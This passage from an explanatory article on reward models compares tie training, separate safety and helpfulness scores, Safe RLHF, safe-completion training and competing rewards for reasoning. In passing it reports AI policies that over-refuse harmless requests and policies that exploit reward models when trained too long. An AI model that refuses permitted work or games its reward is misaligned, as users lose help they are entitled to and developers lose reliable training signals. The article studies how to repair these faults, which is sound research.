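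The model still relies on the irrelevant details to some extent. It does worse when they are unrelated to value than when the correlation is reversed, as a moderate weight on them would produce. When the details run almost exactly against value, they shrink the score gap between two hotels but rarely change which one scores higher. When they vary at random, they can reverse the ranking of two hotels that are close in value. In a simple model with normally distributed differences, giving the irrelevant details 60% of the weight of the genuine ones yields 83% accuracy if they vary at random and 93% if their correlation with value is −0.99. A developer should therefore test with the correlation removed and with it reversed.

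The share of ties in this experiment is unclear. Moya and colleagues report α = 0.3, which by their formula means 70% ties, but in places they call α the tie fraction, which would mean 30%. In their neural network experiment, where 25% of the pairs were ties, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose from about 25% to about 70%. Ties made little difference when the training set was small, because most of the error then came from a lack of data.

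#### Choosing which ties to use

A tie on which the reward model already gives equal scores teaches it nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* calculates how much each tie would reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. For a tie with score gap m, the first-order effect is proportional to

tanh(m/2) × alignment.

The first factor is the strength of the push. The second measures whether the push opposes the model's current reliance, once the other weights have adjusted. In a linear model, the calculation predicted the measured effect of single ties with an error of 4.2%.

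Calculating alignment for a neural network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried a rule that needs less. They train a model on the ordinary comparisons, use it to score every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction. They prove that if the ties follow a certain normal distribution, this rule is the best on average among those that use only the gaps.

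They tested the rule on hotels and on a safety dataset in which safe responses usually had more emojis than unsafe ones. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by the rule and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The safe response was always the preferred one in the emoji task, so that task did not test tradeoffs between safety and helpfulness.

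The rule assumes that every candidate is a real tie, and it can be dangerous when some are not. A large score gap may mean that the model is relying on a spurious feature, or that one response is better. Suppose 5% of 2,000 candidates are false ties, and their score gaps are typically three times as large as those of real ties. Keeping the 200 candidates with the largest gaps raises the share of false ties to about 28%. If a rewrite accidentally dropped a safety warning, the rule would tend to select that pair, and training would teach the reward model that the warning doesn't matter. People should read the selected pairs before anyone trains on them.

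#### Why ties cannot set the exchange rate

A tie between two equally safe and equally helpful responses contains no information about how to weigh safety against helpfulness, because both weights multiply a difference of zero. Such ties are useful for removing weight from features that should have none.

Removing a spurious feature may expose a wrong exchange rate. In the invented audit of the lock-picking answers, ties that removed the effect of the apology would cut the refusal's lead over the full answer from 3.0 points to about 1.4. The remaining weights still give an exchange rate of 1.7, below the target of 3. The apology's effect had masked a safety weight that was too low, so the developer has to measure the exchange rate again after the repair.

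Two responses can also be equally good overall while differing in both safety and helpfulness. If safety has a weight of 3 and helpfulness a weight of 1, a response that is safer by 1 and less helpful by 3 ties with the other. A tie label on this pair gives information about the rate at which safety trades off against helpfulness, but only because people judged the tradeoff first. If one response is safer by 1 and less helpful by 1, and a labeller marks the pair as a tie because the choice is difficult, training pushes the rate towards 1. Developers who reuse tied pairs should check that the responses in each are about equally safe and about equally helpful.

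#### Objections to tie training

Adding ties, or pairs of equally good responses, weakens the correlation between a spurious feature and quality in the dataset. The developer does not have to identify the feature, because varied ties reduce the weight of any feature that differs between their responses. Most of the work is finding equally good pairs, but some labelling forms already offer a tie option, so the pairs may be available.

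A harder objection is that labellers may themselves confuse looking good with being good. If they can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, they may call it a tie with a correct one. Ties chosen after careful checking can reduce a reward model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but they can't remove errors that careful labellers also make.

A developer might also ask people to pick the slightly better response instead of randomising the label. This would work if the judges were unbiased, but a preference for confident or flattering prose is most likely to decide the closest choices. The developer could also collect pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. These pairs reduce the feature's weight more strongly, but the developer has to identify the feature first, and too many such pairs can make its weight negative.

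### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

When two sets of labels conflict, a developer can train two reward models instead of one, as Touvron and colleagues did for Llama 2 in 2023. They argued that a single model would have to distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better response, and that the tension between helpfulness and safety might interfere with its training.

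On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 72.0% of the time and the safety model 55.4%. On the harmlessness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 71.0% of the time and the safety model 74.7%, a much smaller gap. The helpfulness model's training mix included safety comparisons, so its score probably reflects some safety as well. If a developer adds a separate safety score to the score from such a model, safety is counted twice and gets more weight relative to helpfulness than the developer chose.

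A developer who uses separate reward models also has to decide when each should apply. Tanwar and Atanasova give an example in which the harmlessness-only model scores refusing a request about an email above answering it, because it treats the request as a privacy violation. The helpfulness-only and mixed models score an informative answer higher. If the developer uses only the harmlessness model to score responses to that prompt, the policy learns to refuse it.

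#### One score per prompt in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a more recent version of this design in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For helpfulness, it used 66,000 pairs that its model DeepSeek-V3 had judged four times each, with the order of the responses randomised. It kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1, another filter that removes close calls. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety reward model learned to classify single responses instead of comparing two.

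In reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and responses to it earned only the corresponding reward. No reward therefore reflected both a gain in one quality and a loss in the other. The table illustrates the possible effect with the lock example, giving the trained policy's responses at β = 1 with the earlier safety and helpfulness ratings as scores.

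| Reward for this prompt | Garbled instructions | Flat refusal | Careful partial answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2% | 69% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Helpfulness only | 6% | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 3 × safety + helpfulness | 0% | 24% | 75% | 0.4% |

The refusal and the partial answer are equally safe, so no amount of training on the safety score alone will favour the partial answer, while training on the helpfulness score alone favours the full answer. Whoever sorts the prompts between the two scores therefore decides the tradeoff, in effect giving safety all the weight on some prompts and none on others. Anthropic's 2022 labels had the same problem.

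This example leaves out everything else that shapes a real policy, such as earlier training on good partial answers. DeepSeek also used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. A short run limits how far the policy can move in the wrong direction, but doesn't teach it how to judge tradeoffs.

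#### Who sets the rule that combines them

If both scores apply to every prompt, someone has to choose how to combine them. A weighted sum states the exchange rate openly, and people's choices can determine it. Once each response has a safety score and a helpfulness score, the developer can fit

P(first response wins) = σ(a × safety difference + b × helpfulness difference)

to a few hundred overall judgements on tradeoff pairs, by topic if necessary. This is the two-weight problem again, and much easier than learning the exchange rate from raw text. It works only if each score measures what its name says, which the auditor can check with edits.

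*Safe RLHF* (2023) adjusts the weight on harm during training. Labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and training maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. In methods of this type, the weight, λ, rises when average harm exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. λ is the amount of helpfulness that training gives up to avoid one unit of harm, so the limit determines the exchange rate between the two. In the paper's experiments, this balanced the two objectives better than fixed weights did. The developer still chooses the limit, and a limit on average harm allows a few dangerous answers if the rest are harmless enough.

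Other rules use the scores' absolute levels, which comparisons do not determine. If the developer multiplies the two scores, the ratings in the lock example give the partial answer 3 × 2 = 6 and the full answer 1 × 5 = 5. Subtracting one point from both helpfulness scores changes no Bradley-Terry prediction, but the products become 3 and 4, so the full answer now scores higher. A rule such as "use the safety score whenever it falls below some threshold" has the same problem. Products and thresholds need scores with a fixed meaning, such as ratings against a written policy.

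### Rewarding safe and helpful answers together

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies two such scores. Yuan and colleagues give every response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and set

reward = h × s.

A response that severely violates the policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A response with a milder violation loses part of its reward.

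If the lock example's ratings are rescaled so that the partial answer has s = 1 and h = 0.4 and the full answer has s = 0.33 and h = 1, the partial answer wins by 0.40 to 0.33. If a more lenient safety grader gave the full answer s = 0.45, the full answer would win. The formula and the graders' scales therefore set the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. This rate varies across responses, because near any given response one unit of safety is worth h/s units of helpfulness.

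The formula also gives a refusal with h = 0 no reward, the same as a severe violation, so training would not favor the refusal over dangerous instructions. OpenAI gives refusals credit for useful alternatives, which prevents this if the grader applies the credit reliably.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method with two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse, although these models differ in many other ways. For 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people reviewed each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

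| Comparison | Share rated safe: refusal training | Share rated safe: safe completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers also judged which answer better balanced safety and helpfulness overall, a judgement that most preference datasets lack, and they clearly preferred safe completion. In the controlled experiment, the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

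The automatic evaluation is less independent of the training. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but the rubric rates hard refusals lowest and refusals with advice or alternatives higher, which the training also rewards. The evaluation also averaged helpfulness over safe responses only, so the two models' averages cover different sets of answers. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious, since safe completion generally made unsafe answers less harmful.

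#### Competing rewards for reasoning and answer

Over-refusal can also happen because a policy can't tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tackle this problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They found that several open models rarely considered harmful interpretations in their reasoning, and that when the reasoning did become harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

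The method rewards the reasoning and the answer separately on harmful prompts. The reasoning gets a higher reward for exploring harmful ideas, up to a cap, and the answer gets a higher reward for being safe. On harmless prompts, the whole response gets a helpfulness reward. The aim is a model that can consider what a request might be for and still give the right answer.

Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole response did not work. The model learned early to answer safely, but its reasoning kept getting more harmful as training continued, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. When the researchers skipped responses that were already safe, the reasoning became less harmful, because safe answers usually followed safe reasoning. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text solved both problems.

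The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. A model trained with only the answer reward on harmful prompts scored 0.892, and one trained with the summed rewards applied to the whole response scored 0.910. The combined measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates, which favors models that do much better on one than the other. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, the same as one with 71% on both. The measure also counts any reply other than a refusal as an answer, so a vague reply counts as much as a useful one.

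The method still sorts training prompts into harmful and harmless, so the policy learns to tell them apart but not how much help to give when a request could be either. The method also produces harmful text in the reasoning, which a developer would have to hide from users.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Sign | Repair | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few tradeoff pairs | Few in the count; models trained on different samples disagree on tradeoffs | Collect them from borderline prompts and from the trained policy | Labellers may be biased, or the pairs may miss some topics |
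| Labelling objective tied to prompt type | Low accuracy when objective and prompt type do not match | Judge each type of prompt under both objectives | Nobody has yet weighed the objectives against each other |
| Reward model misses a quality that matters | The score hardly moves when an edit changes that quality | Counterfactual pairs | The number of pairs may set the exchange rate |
| Spurious feature | Edits to wording or format alone move the score | Ties, chosen by score gap and checked by people | False ties; the exchange rate may still be wrong |
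| One score for conflicting objectives | The reward model fits neither objective well, even on its training data | Separate scores | Someone has to choose the rule that combines them |
| Wrong exchange rate between sound scores | The safer response wins too often or too rarely on tradeoff pairs | Refit the weights to overall judgements | The right rate may vary by topic, and people may disagree |
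| Training rewards flat refusals | The policy refuses without offering alternatives | Safe-completion training | The graders' scales set the exchange rate |
| Policy can't recognise dangerous requests | It refuses many safe requests and answers many dangerous ones | Competing rewards for reasoning and answer | Harmful reasoning; the main test used one small model |
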